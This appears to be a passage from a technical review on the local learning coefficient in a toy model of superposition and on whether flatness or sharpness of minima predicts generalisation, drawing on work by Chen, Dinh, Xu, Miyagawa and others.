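The toy model of superposition shows what the coefficient can record during training. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analyse a version that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

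output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each of the six columns of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input, and b contains six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

| Arrangement | Local learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
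| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

During training, the loss stays level near one arrangement, then drops suddenly as the network moves to another. In one sequence, the arrows went from a square to a pentagon, and the network then began to output a constant guess for the sixth input. Chen and colleagues found that the estimated coefficient rose as the loss fell.

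The coefficient indicates that the network's parameters have less freedom, but not what the network has learned to represent. The last two arrangements in the table have the same coefficient, although only the hexagon represents the sixth input. Going from the first pentagon to the hexagon fixes three parameters that were free, the two coordinates of an arrow and its bias, and each adds ½ to the coefficient. The Hessian should also have three more non-zero eigenvalues, 17 instead of 14, so detecting this change doesn't require higher-order terms.

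The theory behind the coefficient is also more about Bayesian learning than gradient descent. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. With few examples, it favours arrangements with a low coefficient even if their loss is higher, but the loss matters more as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and sampling confirmed this at between 600 and 700. They never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They conjecture that every transition in SGD has a Bayesian counterpart, but a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in SGD.

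Researchers usually estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones, measuring the average rise in loss, and multiplying it by n/log n, where n is the number of examples. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some highly degenerate points unless they tuned the sampler further, although the ranking of the points was still correct. The definition also applies only at a minimum, while researchers mostly use the estimate in the middle of training.

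Existing comparisons of the local learning coefficient with the Hessian on the same runs are partial. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) records the coefficient and the trace of the Hessian throughout training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracks the trace and an estimate of the number of non-zero eigenvalues. That estimate took more computation than the trace, depended more on the chosen settings and matched the stages of training less well, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive. Muta and Imaizumi compare the coefficient with full Hessian spectra, but at weights they constructed by hand.

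None of these works tracks the individual eigenvalues, the alignment fraction and the coefficient through a single training run. The toy model would suit this well, because its Hessian has only 324 entries. If the count of non-zero eigenvalues rises from 14 to 17 whenever the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5, the coefficient gives no information beyond the spectrum in that model. The squares would be a harder test, because the loss is not smooth at those points.

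### From sharpness to performance on new data

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back at least to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The intuition is that if small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss, the network does not depend on fine details of the training set. But Dinh's rescaling gives sharp and flat copies of a network that make the same predictions on new data, so a flatter minimum does not always generalise better.

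A defender of flatness as a diagnostic can reply that nobody trains a network and then rescales it. Among the minima that training reaches, the flatter ones might still generalise better, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which they did. This reply holds only if training does not itself produce sharp copies of good solutions.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model of deep linear networks whose labels contain random noise. It builds on earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate η approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients. Among weight settings that fit equally well, SGD should therefore favour the one whose gradients fluctuate least. That setting is also the flattest if the noise is equally strong in every output, but not otherwise.

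For example, let a two-layer network copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. Each input passes through its own hidden unit, with second-layer weight a₁ or a₂ and first-layer weight 1/a₁ or 1/a₂. Let the label noise have variance 1 in the first output and σ² in the second. The trace of the Hessian and the size of the gradient fluctuations are then

trace = 2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)
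fluctuation = 2(a₁² + σ²a₂²) + (1 + σ²)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

The trace is lowest when both weights are 1. The fluctuation is lowest there only if σ² is also 1.

| | Noise variances 1 and 1 | Noise variances 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 1 and 1 | 2.67 and 0.84 |
| First-layer weights | 1 and 1 | 0.38 and 1.19 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 8 | 18.7 |
| Sharpness λ₁ | 2 | 8.5 |

In the gradients of the second-layer weights leading to the noisy output, that output's errors are multiplied by the hidden units' signals, so weakening the first hidden signal reduces the gradients' fluctuations. The network can compensate with a large weight on the first output, which adds little fluctuation because that output has little noise. The networks in the two columns compute the same function and have the same error on new data, but one is more than four times as sharp as the other.

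Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, on regression and classification. Trained networks were sharper when the noise was more unequal. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched to full-batch descent, so this effect differs from the progressive sharpening that full-batch training produces. Their theory covers small learning rates and stable training. It does not cover the path to the final weights or the edge of stability, where instability might limit sharpness before noise could raise it much.

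Invariant measures avoid the problem of equivalent copies, and recent work proves a connection between them and generalisation. Miyagawa shows that low invariant flatness values, meaning a small trace, limit how steeply the output changes with the input at the training examples. If new inputs lie close enough to the training inputs, this also limits the error on the new inputs. The implication holds in one direction only, so a network with a large trace may generalise just as well. Miyagawa's experiment tests an earlier step in the argument, the bound of 2B/η on the trace for batch size B and learning rate η. A ReLU network with 10 hidden units satisfied the bound in all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size. The experiment did not compare flatness with test error.

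Muta and Imaizumi bound the gap between training loss and expected loss by a quantity that grows with the square root of c/n, so a lower local learning coefficient gives a tighter bound. The bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. With c = 7 and the bound's two other main constants set to 1, its leading term is 96√(14/n), which stays above 1 until n reaches about 129,000. If the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for smaller samples. It also applies only near weights that achieve the best possible expected loss.

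A direct test would be to train many small networks that all fit the same data and check whether a flatness measure predicts their test error. It should include rescaled copies of each network as controls. Varying the label noise separately in each output would then show whether the measure still predicts test error when noise also changes the sharpness.
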